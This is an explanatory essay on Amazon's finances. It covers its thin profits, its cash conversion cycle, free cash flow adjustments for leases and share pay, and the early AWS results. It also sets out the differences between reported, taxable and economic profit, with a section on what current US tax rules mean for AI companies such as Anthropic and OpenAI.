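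Under US rules, a company can treat the cost of writing software for its own use as an asset during the development stage and spread that cost over the software's life, which Amazon estimated at two years in its 2008 filing. It must expense design and maintenance immediately. In 2014 Amazon recorded $641 million of software and website costs as assets and charged $559 million for software from earlier years, so the rule lowered that year's expenses by only about $80 million. Treating more of Amazon's development spending as an asset would result in a higher reported profit.

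Some of the $9.3 billion, however, paid for running the servers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division, which customers were already paying to use. Amazon did not say how much of the total went on new products and how much on keeping existing ones running.

Warehouses were the second large cost. Amazon said it had seven fulfilment centres in the United States and four elsewhere in 2004. At the end of 2014 it occupied about 103 million square feet of warehouses, data centres and similar buildings, and owned only about 1% of that space. A company has to pay rent and wages for a new leased warehouse before there are enough orders to keep it busy, so each opening tends to reduce profit at first.

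Amazon also spent heavily on Prime, a membership scheme launched in February 2005 that offered unlimited two-day delivery for $79 a year. In 2014 Amazon paid $8.7 billion for shipping and collected $4.5 billion from customers towards it, leaving a shortfall of $4.2 billion, up from $2.9 billion in 2012. Amazon describes its shipping offers as marketing tools, but it counts shipping as part of the cost of the goods it sells. Amazon said it also spent $1.3 billion on Prime's video service in 2014.

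Some of the money went on failures. In 2014 Amazon recorded charges of $170 million for unsold stock of its Fire phone and for components it had promised to buy. That was almost as much as its operating income for the year.

### How growth brought in cash

The cash conversion cycle is the number of days between paying suppliers for goods and collecting the money from customers:

days of stock + days owed by customers − days owed to suppliers

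Days of stock is how long goods wait in the warehouse before someone buys them. Days owed by customers is how long customers take to pay, and days owed to suppliers is how long the company takes to pay suppliers. Amazon uses the same calculation in its filings and calls it the operating cycle.

Suppose Tern Lamps, the invented company, now sells 100 lamps a day at $100 each. It pays its supplier $80 for each lamp and spends another $20 on running costs on the day of sale, so it makes no profit. A lamp stays in the warehouse for 40 days, customers pay immediately, and Tern pays the supplier 70 days after delivery. Tern's cycle is 40 + 0 − 70, or minus 30 days, so it can use the $80 it owes on each lamp for 30 days after the sale.

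| Dollars | 100 lamps a day | 200 lamps a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tern owes its supplier (70 days) | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Tern's stock (40 days) | 320,000 | 640,000 |
| Difference, which Tern holds in cash | 240,000 | 480,000 |

When Tern doubles its sales, its cash rises by $240,000 even if it makes no profit. It could spend that on a warehouse without borrowing. But the extra cash arrives only while sales are growing. If they stay at 200 lamps a day, Tern gets no more, and if they fall back to 100, it has to pay out $240,000 as old bills come due.

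Suppliers' terms matter just as much. If the supplier wanted its money after 20 days, the cycle would be plus 20 days, and Tern would need to find $160,000 to double its sales. In 2001, Suria and colleagues feared that Amazon's suppliers would make this kind of change.

Amazon's cycle was similar to Tern's. In 2007 it sold and replaced its stock 13 times, so goods took about 28 days to sell on average, and at the end of the year it was taking 57 days to pay suppliers. In 2014 it replaced its stock only nine times, or about every 41 days, but it was taking 73 days to pay. Most shoppers paid by credit card, so Amazon received their money quickly. In both years it had customers' money for roughly a month before it paid for the goods. At its 2014 rate of spending on goods, a month's delay gave it the use of about $5 billion.

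Amazon's inventory had sold much faster in earlier years, turning over 19 times in 2002, or about once every 19 days (Amazon, 2003). Amazon said the later slowdown came partly from selling new kinds of products. It kept its cash advantage because it also took longer to pay its suppliers.

Fortune's *In defense of Amazon* (2013) quotes the venture capitalist Michael Moritz, who wrote that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that suppliers and customers had financed Amazon's entire business. That leaves out the lenders who had put more than $2 billion into Amazon before 2001, but it fairly describes the next few years. From 2004 to 2007, Amazon's operations brought in $3.4 billion and its capital expenditure was only $0.7 billion. Amazon kept growing while it reduced its long-term debt from $1.9 billion to $1.3 billion.

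Suppliers' credit still mattered from 2012 to 2014, but it explains less of Amazon's cash flow in those years. Amazon lost a total of $6 million over the three years, while its operations brought in $16.5 billion in cash. Much of the difference was depreciation and stock-based compensation, which are non-cash charges. Amazon said these charges were the main reason its operating cash flow grew in 2014, and that changes in working capital partly offset them.

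Cash from operations covered Amazon's $12.1 billion of capital expenditure from 2012 to 2014. But Amazon also raised about $10 billion, mostly by selling bonds, repaid about $3.5 billion of debt and leases, and acquired $6.7 billion of property and equipment through leases. It was not short of money, with $17.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2014. Unlike in 2000, it could borrow cheaply and for decades. Its new bonds paid between 2.6% and 4.95%, and some were not due until 2044.

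### Why growing profits can drain cash

In the *2004 Letter to Shareholders*, Bezos invents a company with a machine that carries passengers. The company earned more every year but kept running out of cash, unlike Tern, which earned nothing but collected cash as it grew. The yearly figures, copied from the letter's income and cash flow tables, show how this happened.

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
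|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sales | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Costs paid in cash | −50 | −100 | −200 | −400 |
| Depreciation | −40 | −80 | −160 | −320 |
| Earnings | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Operating cash flow | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Machines bought | −160 | −160 | −320 | −640 |
| Free cash flow | −110 | −60 | −120 | −240 |

In the first year the company pays $160 million for a machine but counts only $40 million as an expense. It then buys more machines before the first has paid for itself, and the gap between what it has spent and what it has counted as an expense keeps widening. In the fourth year it spends $640 million on new machines, while all eight machines together bring in $400 million.

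Bezos pointed out that EBITDA would be just as misleading to an investor. It leaves out depreciation, so in this example it equals operating cash flow and doubles every year. He argued that a company can reduce its value to shareholders by growing its earnings if the growth needs more capital than the future cash flows are worth.

If the entrepreneur stopped buying machines after the fourth year, the eight machines would cost a total of $1.28 billion and bring in $1.6 billion over their lives. The company would end up $320 million ahead, which is less than an investor could have earned elsewhere at 12%.

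When Bezos wrote the letter, Amazon needed far less equipment for its sales than the machine company, which spent $160 million on equipment to make its first $100 million of sales. In 2004 Amazon spent $89 million on equipment and had sales of $6.9 billion, so it spent about 1.3 cents per dollar of sales. Amazon reported that its free cash flow grew by 38% that year to $477 million, slightly more than its operating income. Free cash flow therefore made Amazon look better than operating income did, which may be one reason Bezos preferred it, though his argument for it does not depend on that.

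By 2014 Amazon was spending 5.5 cents on equipment and software for every dollar of sales, not counting leases. It had moved somewhat closer to the business Bezos had warned about.

### Did Amazon choose to make so little?

By 2013 Amazon's lack of profit had become a joke among people who followed the company. Wei's *Amazon and the "profitless business model" fallacy* (2013) quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who called Amazon "a charitable organization being run by elements of the investment community". Wei, who had worked at Amazon until 2004 and still owned shares, thought such jokes misunderstood the company. A passage in Elezea's *Misunderstanding Amazon* (2014) gives one alternative explanation, that Amazon had taken on large fixed costs to serve more customers than it yet had. On this view, Amazon would become profitable when its sales caught up, and could do so sooner by building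 fewer warehouses.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans gave the fullest explanation in *Why Amazon Has No Profits* (2014). He argued that Amazon was dozens of businesses with separate accounts, such as shoes in Germany or electronics in France. In his account, the older businesses made money, the newer ones lost it, and Amazon spent the older ones' earnings on starting more. Net income stayed so close to zero, quarter after quarter, that Evans thought it must be deliberate.

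Evans also rejected the idea that Amazon was simply selling goods too cheaply. About 40% of the items sold on its site belonged to other sellers, who set their own prices and paid Amazon a fee.

Evans then turned to cash. Amazon's operating cash flow had stayed at roughly the same percentage of sales for a decade, but its free cash flow had fallen because it was spending much more on buildings and equipment. If capital expenditure had stayed at its 2009 share of sales, Amazon would have kept about $3 billion more over the latest twelve months. Evans considered four explanations:

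- Amazon was building space for a wider range of products.
- It was putting warehouses closer to customers, which makes delivery faster and cheaper.
- It was building data centres for AWS.
- Its existing business was becoming more expensive to run.

Only the last of these would be bad news, since Amazon would then have to keep spending just to stay where it was. Evans thought it unlikely, because the cost of running warehouses had not changed and the share of goods from outside sellers had not risen nearly as fast as capital expenditure. But he admitted that outsiders could not be sure.

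Amazon's figures support some of this. Its capital expenditure rose from 1.5% of sales in 2007 to 5.5% in 2014, as Evans described. But operating cash flow also fell, from 10.2% of sales in 2010 to 7.7% in 2014, so capital spending does not explain everything. Warehouse, customer service and payment costs rose from 10.5% of sales in 2012 to 12.1% in 2014. The existing business may have been getting more expensive to run, or the rise may have come from the growth in outside sellers, since Amazon handles and ships many of their goods but counts only its fee as sales.

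The stronger evidence for Evans came later, when Amazon's operating income rose from $178 million in 2014 to $4.2 billion in 2016 while its sales grew by 20% in 2015 and 27% in 2016. Amazon did not have to stop growing to make a profit. Still, its earlier low profits were not entirely a choice. Amazon chose to hire thousands of engineers, but it was also left with unsold phones, and it might have lost many customers if it had spent less on delivery.

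### What free cash flow left out

People who defended Amazon by citing its free cash flow faced two objections, one about leases and one about paying employees in shares. Both use figures that Amazon published.

When Amazon buys a server outright, the price counts as capital expenditure and reduces free cash flow at once. If it instead acquires the server through a capital lease, it pays over several years, and accounting rules treat the lease as a purchase on credit. The price is never counted as capital expenditure, and most of each payment is recorded under financing as debt repayment. Free cash flow can therefore look healthy while a company is acquiring a lot of equipment.

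Amazon acquired $4.0 billion of property and equipment under capital leases in 2014, up from $0.8 billion in 2012, and said the increase was mainly for AWS. Its annual report gave three versions of free cash flow.

| Millions of dollars | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 395 | 2,031 | 1,949 | 4,375 |
| After repayments on leases | −111 | 1,251 | 529 | 1,669 |
| As if Amazon had paid cash for equipment under capital leases | −427 | 159 | −2,194 | −2,462 |

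On the last of these measures, Amazon spent about $2.5 billion more than its operations brought in over three years, so it was not paying for all its growth out of its own cash, although Evans's argument implied that it was. The leases may still have been a good idea, and a growing company will always look worst on a measure that counts the full price of new equipment at once. Amazon has continued to publish figures that allow for leases, and for 2024 it reported free cash flow of $36.2 billion after adjusting for equipment leases.

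A similar objection is that free cash flow leaves out stock-based compensation, which was $1.5 billion at Amazon in 2014. Amazon acknowledged that its cash salaries would have been higher without share pay. Subtracting it would reduce that year's free cash flow from $1.9 billion to about $450 million. Counting leased equipment as a cash purchase as well would turn that into an outflow of about $3.7 billion.

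Other shareholders were diluted only modestly in 2014, when the number of shares, including those promised to staff, rose by about 1.5%. But Amazon has sometimes paid cash to limit dilution. In 2012 it spent $960 million buying back its own shares, more than the $833 million of share pay it recorded that year. Free cash flow left out both amounts. Evans did not address this problem in 2014, and his later essay *Amazon's profits, AWS and advertising* mentioned share pay only as something worth looking into.

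Outsiders also could not check which parts of Amazon made money, although Evans's argument depended on it. Evans had written a year earlier, in *Amazon's profits* (2013), "You don't actually know what the profits are". Until 2015 Amazon split its results into only two divisions, North America and International. It included AWS in a North American sales category called "Other", along with advertising and credit cards, and did not report AWS's profit. After 2010 Amazon also stopped reporting its warehouses separately from its data centres, just as it was spending much more on both.

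### The first figures for Amazon Web Services

In April 2015 Amazon began to report AWS as a separate division. AWS's first-quarter sales rose from $1.05 billion in 2014 to $1.57 billion in 2015 (Computer Weekly, 2015), and its operating income rose from $245 million to $265 million (AWSInsider, 2015). In the first quarter of 2015, Amazon as a whole had an operating income of $255 million, less than AWS alone, and a net loss of $57 million (Amazon, 2015).

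The comparison exaggerates how much AWS contributed, because Amazon did not charge share pay to its divisions, as it told analysts on its earnings call. It had forecast that share pay and the amortisation of intangible assets would cost about $450 million in that quarter. If AWS had borne half of that, a lot for a division with 7% of the sales, its profit would have been about $40 million. So AWS was probably profitable even after share pay, but perhaps much less so than reported. The North American retail business also made money before share pay, with operating income of $517 million, or 3.9% of its sales.

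In early 2014, just before the disclosure, AWS made a profit of 23% of its sales before share pay. For that period, this contradicts the common claim that AWS lost money for years and that Amazon's shops supported it. AWS started in 2006, so it had no part in Amazon's losses before 2003. It may well have lost money at first, as new businesses usually do, but Amazon published results on the new basis only for 2013 and 2014, not for earlier years, so no published accounts establish how much or for how long.

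The story may come from confusing profit with cash. AWS had sales of $4.6 billion in 2014. That year Amazon leased $4.0 billion of property and equipment, much of it for AWS, in addition to what it bought. AWS could therefore report a profit and still use more cash than it brought in, like the company in Bezos's example. Jassy, who ran AWS at the time, recalled that its rapid growth had reduced Amazon's free cash flow. At a planning meeting in 2014, a senior colleague asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?", according to Amazon.

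AWS, which did not exist when Amazon first made a profit, went on to produce most of the company's profit. In 2025 it made $45.6 billion of Amazon's $80.0 billion operating income. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating income, based on figures from Xinhua. Evans was right that Amazon's spending was building valuable new businesses, but Amazon did not become highly profitable just because its shops' sales grew faster than their costs.

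Outsiders still cannot fully test the rest of Evans's argument, because Amazon publishes no separate profit for advertising. Its advertising sales were $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and without knowing the profit on them, it is hard to tell how much the shops earn from selling goods.

In 2014 Amazon's supporters excused its weak earnings by pointing to its cash flow, but the pattern has since reversed. In 2025 its net income rose by almost a third while its free cash flow fell to $11.2 billion, mainly because it spent $50.7 billion more on property and equipment than in 2024. By autumn 2026 free cash flow was well below zero. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it announced its third-quarter results, as investors worried about how quickly it was using up cash, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Jassy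 still expected capital spending of $220 billion for the year, up from $128 billion in 2025, and told investors that AWS's sales would grow by 40% in each of the next two years.

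## How does reported profit differ from taxable profit?

In 2004 Amazon earned $356 million before tax and reported a net profit of $588 million. In 2018 it earned about $11.2 billion in the United States and recorded a federal income tax rebate of $129 million for the year instead of owing tax. Both results arose because GAAP and tax law measure profit differently. Amazon's early losses explain the 2004 result but only a small part of the 2018 one, which came more from share pay, tax credits and fast write-offs of equipment.

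### Why companies measure profit twice

GAAP is meant to inform investors, so it requires a company to estimate costs and record them early. Congress wrote tax law to raise money and, in places, to encourage research or investment. Tax law usually makes a company wait until a cost is certain before deducting it. When Amazon closed buildings in 2001, it had to record the future rent as an expense immediately but could deduct most of it only as the rent came due.

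Managers want reported profit to be high and taxable income to be low, and because the two follow different rules, they can often legally achieve both. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders have to estimate a company's tax from a note in its annual report.

Equipment causes one of the largest differences between reported and taxable profit. Tern Lamps, the invented company, depreciates its $300,000 machine over five years and reports a loss of $30,000 in each year. For tax purposes, current US law lets it deduct the whole price in the first year.

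| Thousands of dollars | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result before tax | −30 | −30 | −150 |
| Add back depreciation in the accounts | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Deduct the machine under tax law | −300 | 0 | −300 |
| Taxable result | −270 | 30 | −150 |

The totals are the same, so the fast write-off changes only the timing. Tern's first-year tax loss of $270,000 is a net operating loss, which it can carry forward to reduce later taxable income. But a loss can now cancel only up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. So in the second year Tern pays the 21% federal rate on the remaining $6,000, or $1,260, even though it reports a loss to its shareholders.

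Paying staff in shares creates a permanent difference between reported and taxable profit. Suppose Tern promises its staff shares worth $80,000, and the staff receive them two years later, when they are worth $240,000. Under GAAP the expense stays at $80,000, the shares' value when promised. For tax, Tern can deduct $240,000, their value when they vest (become the employees' own). If the shares had fallen to $20,000, Tern could have deducted only that. For most options, the deduction is the gain an employee makes on exercising them.

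A company can also claim a tax credit for research, based mainly on part of what it pays its researchers. A $100 credit reduces its tax by $100, while a $100 deduction reduces it by $21 at the 21% rate.

Gains on investments also widen the gap between reported and taxable profit. Amazon reported large gains on its investment in Anthropic in 2026, but a company generally owes tax on a rise in the value of shares it owns only when it sells them.

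### Amazon's $2.3 billion of tax losses

At the end of 2001, Amazon had net operating losses of about $2.3 billion for tax purposes, compared with $2.86 billion of losses reported to shareholders since its founding. About $1 billion of the tax losses came from share-based pay that Amazon had never counted as an expense in its accounts, so less than half of its reported losses had become tax losses by then. Amazon could not yet deduct most of what it had lost on stakes in other internet companies, and it would probably never deduct some of the goodwill on companies it had bought with its own shares.

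Under GAAP, a company records the tax it expects to save in future as a deferred tax asset. Amazon calculated that its past losses could save it $770 million in tax, and that costs it had recorded but not yet deducted could save another $400 million. It would save nothing if it never made a taxable profit, or made one only after the losses had expired, which they would begin to do in 2010.

A company must therefore subtract the part of the asset it will probably not use, an amount called the valuation allowance. Amazon had total deferred tax assets of $1,171 million and a valuation allowance of $1,169 million, so it valued these possible tax savings at only $2 million. GAAP gives heavy weight to a history of losses in this judgement, so the allowance did not necessarily mean that Amazon expected to fail.

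### How old losses raised the profit of 2004

After two profitable years, Amazon decided that it would probably use more of its past losses, so it reduced the allowance. The reduction counted as a tax benefit in its accounts. The amounts below are calculated from percentages in Amazon's annual report for 2004, and the total is off by $1 million because of rounding.

| Amazon's tax in 2004 | Millions of dollars |
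|---|---|
| Tax at the 35% federal rate of the time on $356 million | 125 |
| Reduction in the valuation allowance | −364 |
| Foreign losses that brought no tax relief | 9 |
| State taxes and other items | −2 |
| **Tax benefit** | **−233** |

Amazon paid only $4 million in tax that year, so the benefit brought in no cash. It was an estimate, recorded in one year, of the tax Amazon would save over many years. Amazon said in its results announcement that $244 million of the benefit came from past losses, and that without this amount its pro forma net profit would have been $395 million instead of $639 million. Subtracting the same amount from GAAP net income would reduce it from $588 million to about $344 million.

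Amazon (2006) reported that net income fell 39% to $359 million in 2005, although operating income hardly changed. Net income fell because the company recorded a $95 million tax expense, after a $233 million tax benefit in 2004.

Amazon's past tax losses had grown to about $2.6 billion, even though it made a profit in both 2003 and 2004. Share pay is probably the main reason, since staff exercised about 35 million options between 2002 and 2004, and each exercise at a gain gave Amazon a tax deduction. Amazon still kept an allowance of about $530 million against these losses. If it later decided it could use them, nearly all of that sum would be added to shareholders' equity instead of reported profit, because it came from share pay that Amazon had never recorded as an expense in its accounts.

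### The years without federal income tax

The dispute over Amazon's tax concerned years of high profits. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a Washington think tank that has long campaigned to close corporate tax breaks, reported in *Amazon in Its Prime* (2019) that Amazon had paid no federal income tax on US profits of $5.6 billion in 2017 and $11.2 billion in 2018. It calculated a tax rate of minus 1% for 2018. Statista puts Amazon's 2017 tax rebate at about $140 million, and adds that Senator Bernie Sanders told anyone who had paid $119 for Prime that they had paid Amazon more than it paid in tax.

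The federal rate of 21% on $11.2 billion would have come to about $2.35 billion. Most of the difference appears in figures from Amazon's filings that Mashayekhi (2019), in *Why Amazon May Pay No Federal Income Taxes This Year*, collected:

- more than $1 billion from share pay
- $419 million from tax credits
- $565 million of federal tax that Amazon deferred to later years

Together these come to about $2 billion, or four fifths of the gap. Mashayekhi calls the share-pay item a deduction, but a $1 billion deduction would have saved only about $210 million in tax, so the $1 billion figure makes sense only as tax saved. The remaining fifth of the gap is harder to trace. Steve Wamhoff, ITEP's director of federal tax policy, said in its *Amazon Will Pay $0 in Taxes* (2019), "It's hard to know exactly what they're doing."

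Many reports gave Amazon's old losses as a reason it paid no federal income tax for 2018. VPAP's *Amazon pays no federal income tax for 2018, despite soaring profits* relays that explanation from CNN, along with the point that some of Amazon's profits came from abroad. Neither explains much. ITEP's profit figure already left out foreign profit. And if Amazon had saved all $2.6 billion of its 2004 losses for 2018, they would have reduced its tax by about $550 million, less than a quarter of the bill at the full rate.

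These were not Amazon's first years without federal tax, as The Week's *Amazon will pay $0 in federal income taxes* suggests. In 2002, when Amazon made a loss, its current US federal and state income tax was $5,000.

Amazon replied that it paid all the tax it owed in the United States and every other country, including $2.6 billion in corporate tax paid and $3.4 billion in tax expense over three years. It added that its profits remained modest because retail is competitive, and that it had invested more than $160 billion in the United States since 2011. The reply is consistent with ITEP's account because Amazon's totals cover every country where it operates, while ITEP wrote about federal income tax in two years. ITEP's Matthew Gardner acknowledged that public filings only approximate what a company reports to the tax authorities.

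The two sides disagreed about whether the tax breaks changed how much Amazon invested, but nobody accused it of breaking the law. Gardner told Mashayekhi that Amazon would have invested heavily "no matter what", so the government had given up money for nothing. Adam Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, answered that lowering the cost of an investment changes the decisions of large companies too. Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation argued that a company that spends most of its profits on expansion has little left to tax, as Congress intended.

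Writing off equipment quickly mainly delays tax, and Amazon will have to pay the $565 million at some point unless it keeps investing or the law changes. Research credits and share-pay deductions reduce a company's tax for good. But employees pay income tax on the shares they receive, often at a higher rate than the company's 21%, so the government may collect more from the employees than it loses from Amazon's deduction. ITEP's study of 258 large companies is stronger evidence against the tax system. The companies made a profit every year from 2008 to 2015 and paid an average rate of 21.2%, when the official rate was 35%. Amazon's rate over those years was 10.8%.

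### Did Amazon lose money to avoid tax?

Contrary to a popular claim, losing money on purpose to save tax makes a company's owners poorer. A company that wastes $100 saves at most $21 of federal tax at today's rate, or $35 at the rate that applied until 2017, so its owners lose at least $65. A company with no profits also has to wait until it makes some to get the saving. An investor who could earn 12% a year elsewhere would value $21 due in ten years at less than $7 today.

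Amazon had no profits to protect from tax when it made its large losses, and its valuation allowance implied that it could not count on ever using those losses to reduce its tax. Keeping profits low later did not reliably keep its tax low. Amazon recorded a large tax charge in 2012 despite its net loss, and its federal tax was negative in years of record US profit.

A more careful claim is that Amazon spent its profits on growth partly because it could deduct much of that spending at once. Suppose Tern has a taxable profit of $100,000. It can pay $21,000 in tax and keep $79,000, or spend the whole $100,000 on advertising and pay no tax this year.

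| Dollars the advertising brings in next year | Tax at 21% | Left for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 18,900 | 71,100 |
| 100,000 | 21,000 | 79,000 |
| 120,000 | 25,200 | 94,800 |

If the advertising brings in only $90,000, Tern ends up with less than if it had kept the money and paid the tax, even though the advertising was deductible.

Deferring tax does make good spending more rewarding. If Tern's spending brings in $120,000, it has $94,800 after tax, a 20% return on the $79,000 it could have kept. If it had paid its tax first, invested the $79,000 at 20% and then paid tax on the gain, it would have had about $91,500, or $3,300 less. Tax may therefore have encouraged Amazon to hire more engineers and open more warehouses, but it gave Amazon no reason to want losses.

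### The present US rules

Congress has changed the tax rules several times since Amazon used its early losses, most recently in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Past losses | Losses made since 2018 never expire, but they can cancel only 80% of a later year's taxable income |
| Research in the United States | From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread the cost over five years; since 2025 they can deduct it at once |
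| Research abroad | Since 2022, companies have had to spread the cost over fifteen years |
| Equipment | Companies can deduct the full price at once if they acquired it after 19 January 2025 |
| Minimum tax | Since 2023, companies with average reported profits above $1 billion over three years have owed at least 15% of an adjusted version of that profit |

The research rule of 2022 to 2024 could make a company with heavy losses pay tax. A hypothetical AI developer with $1 billion of revenue in 2022, $1.2 billion of US research costs and $300 million of other costs would have reported a loss of $500 million. But it could deduct only a tenth of its research costs in the first year, so its taxable profit would have been $580 million. Without earlier losses or credits, it would have owed about $122 million. The 2025 law lets companies deduct the rest of those US research costs in 2025, or half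 in 2025 and half in 2026.

The minimum tax in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is aimed at companies in the position Amazon was in during 2018. On $11.2 billion of reported profit, the tax would be about $1.7 billion before adjustments. The final bill could be much smaller, because companies can still use fast equipment write-offs and research credits. They would lose the tax advantage of share pay, because the minimum tax uses the expense in the published accounts.

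### What the rules mean for AI companies

An AI company with large past losses would still pay a little federal tax in its first profitable years, because those losses can offset at most 80% of a year's taxable income. With $20 billion of past tax losses and $10 billion of taxable income a year, it could deduct $8 billion a year and would owe $420 million before credits, or 4.2% of its taxable income before the deduction. The losses would run out in the third year. Amazon's early losses were not subject to the 80% limit, but they could expire.

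A buyer cannot take over a failed company and freely use its tax losses. If large shareholders increase their combined stake by more than 50 percentage points within three years, the law limits how much of the old losses the company can use each year. The limit is the company's value multiplied by an interest rate that the tax authorities publish. At 3.5%, a company worth $500 billion could use $17.5 billion of old losses a year, while one worth $1 billion could use $35 million.

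Fast write-offs of equipment help the company that owns the computers. AI developers rent much of their computing power and deduct the rent as a running cost. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which can write off the servers it owns.

The AI companies' reported losses are a poor guide to their tax losses, mainly because they include fair-value charges, which a company records when its convertible notes and similar instruments rise in value. A company generally cannot deduct these charges. If the holders exchange the notes for shares, the company still gets no deduction, because tax law recognises no gain or loss when a company issues its own shares. If it buys the notes back for cash, it cannot deduct most of the extra cost that comes from the right to convert. The charges will therefore probably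 never save Anthropic or OpenAI any ordinary income tax. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes Anthropic's notes as already converted in effect.

The table excludes the fair-value charges and takes 21% of the remainder. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) also puts that year's operating loss at more than $8 billion. The net loss for 2026 comes from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The OpenAI figures are from Cape Fear Advisors.

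| Billions of dollars | Net loss | Loss without fair-value charges | Most it could save in federal tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42 | about 8 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 80.7 | about 8.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 60.4 | 20.9 (operating loss) | 4.4 |

Applying the 21% tax rate to the net losses gives tax savings of $38 billion, nearly five times too much. The smaller figures are also rough, because they exclude research costs left over from 2022 to 2024, and employees' shares could make the true tax losses much larger. If staff receive shares or exercise options when Anthropic lists on the stock market, its deduction will depend on the share price at that time and could exceed its total operating losses to date.

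Fair-value charges may matter more for the minimum tax, which starts from the published profit or loss. Charges as large as Anthropic's could keep its three-year average profit below $1 billion for several years after it became profitable. That depends on the Treasury's rules, which since 2025 have let companies leave some unrealised gains and losses out of the calculation.

Companies with a long record of losses usually keep a valuation allowance against most of their deferred tax assets. If OpenAI or Anthropic becomes steadily profitable, it will probably reduce its allowance as Amazon did in 2004, and its net income for that quarter could jump without any change in its sales, costs, operating income or cash.

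## How does reported profit differ from economic profit?

Under GAAP, a company deducts the interest it pays to lenders but nothing for the use of its shareholders' money. Economic profit is what remains after deducting a return for both. By that measure, Amazon's early losses were much larger than the $3 billion it reported, because its investors' money could have been earning a return elsewhere. US rules also require companies to expense most research spending immediately. This lowered Amazon's reported profit a lot between 2012 and 2014 but explains very little of its losses before 2003.

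### Charging for the use of money

Economic profit = operating profit after tax − (capital employed × cost of capital)

Capital employed is the money tied up in the business's equipment, stock and other assets, less what it owes suppliers and other short-term creditors. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Safari Books Online's *From Accounting to Economics* points out that both groups want a return. Because the cost of capital already includes the lenders' return, the calculation starts from profit before interest to avoid counting that return twice.

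Tern Lamps, the invented company, started with $100,000 from its founders and a $200,000 bank loan at 5%. If the founders could earn 12% on a similar venture, their money costs $12,000 for the year and the loan costs $10,000. The total is $22,000, or about 7.3% of the $300,000. Adding it to Tern's operating loss of $20,000 gives an economic loss of $42,000.

Tern would need an operating profit of $22,000 to reach an economic profit of zero. After paying the bank, it would report a net profit of $12,000, but its founders would be no better off than if they had invested elsewhere.

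A company can also earn less and still create more value. McKinsey's *Measuring the performance and value creation of capital light businesses* compares two hypothetical companies that each sell $100 million of goods. One owns $50 million of plant, and the other has no plant and higher running costs.

| Millions of dollars | Owns its plant | Has no plant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit after tax | 7.3 | 3.6 |
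| Capital employed | 55 | 5 |
| Charge for capital at 7.5% | −4.1 | −0.4 |
| Economic profit | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The company with the plant reports twice the profit, but almost all of the difference goes on paying for the plant.

### What a past loss costs

If investors lose $3 billion that could have earned 12% a year elsewhere, they need about $9.3 billion ten years later to be as well off. At McKinsey's rate of 7.5%, they would need about $6.2 billion. Nobody can observe the right rate, but investors usually want a higher return from a young company with large debts than from an established one.

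Amazon's losses came over several years, so the calculation has to start at a different date for each year's loss. The table shows two running totals of the losses not yet offset by later profits. Both rise with each year's net loss and fall with each year's net profit, and the second also grows by 12% a year.

| Billions of dollars, end of year | Losses not yet recovered | The same with 12% a year |
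|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 2007 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 2009 | none | about 4.3 |
| 2014 | none | about 4.9 |
| 2016 | none | about 3.1 |

By the end of 2009 Amazon's reported profits had made up for all its earlier losses. But after a charge of 12% a year for the use of investors' money, the shortfall was larger in 2014 than in 2003, because profits over that period were smaller than the yearly return on the money already lost.

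The second total does not measure what shareholders earned. Amazon had never paid a dividend by the end of 2014, so their return came from the share price, which depends on expected future profits, and it varied with when they bought. The shares never traded above $12.24 in the last quarter of 2001 or below $284 in 2014, according to Amazon's annual reports for those years. Anyone who bought in that quarter and held until 2014 had at least 23 times their money. But someone who paid the peak price of $91.50 in early 2000 needed a price of $447 by early 2014 to have earned 12% a year, and the highest price that quarter was $408.

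A single year's economic profit can leave out the cost of earlier losses, because losses reduce the capital in a company's books. By the end of 2001, Amazon had raised about $3.6 billion in long-term debt and share capital, but its accumulated losses had reduced its book capital to about $0.7 billion. A 12% capital charge for 2002 would be about $440 million on the money raised but only $88 million on the book figure, which leaves out most of what investors had put in.

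### Why research is an expense and a warehouse is an asset

A company spreads the cost of a warehouse over the building's life, but it usually has to count the pay of engineers who develop a product as an expense in the year they do the work. The Financial Accounting Standards Board set this rule for research and development in October 1974, and KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) traces the present guidance to it. The rule also applies to a machine bought for one research project if the company could not use it for anything else.

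Kothari, Laguerre and Leone (2000), in *Capitalization versus Expensing*, set out the board's reasons. The board thought the benefits of research were too uncertain, and too loosely related to its cost, for recording research as an asset to help anyone judge a company's earning potential. It also considered each project separately. If ten independent projects each have a one in five chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed, but the company cannot tell in advance which spending will produce the benefit. Bierman and Dukes argued in 1975 that the board had overestimated the risk by ignoring diversification across projects.

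Lenders had another reason to like the rule, since they can sell a failed borrower's warehouse but can seldom get much for its half-finished research.

Kothari and colleagues tested whether research is riskier than buildings and machines. Using more than 50,000 yearly observations of companies between 1972 and 1992, they measured how much each company's earnings varied over the next five years. They related this variation to the company's research and capital spending, allowing for its size, debt, industry and growth. A dollar of research was associated with about three times as much variation as a dollar of capital spending. The result held when they added research and depreciation back to earnings, so the accounting rule did not produce it. But highly variable earnings may include large successes, and the researchers made no recommendation on how to account for research.

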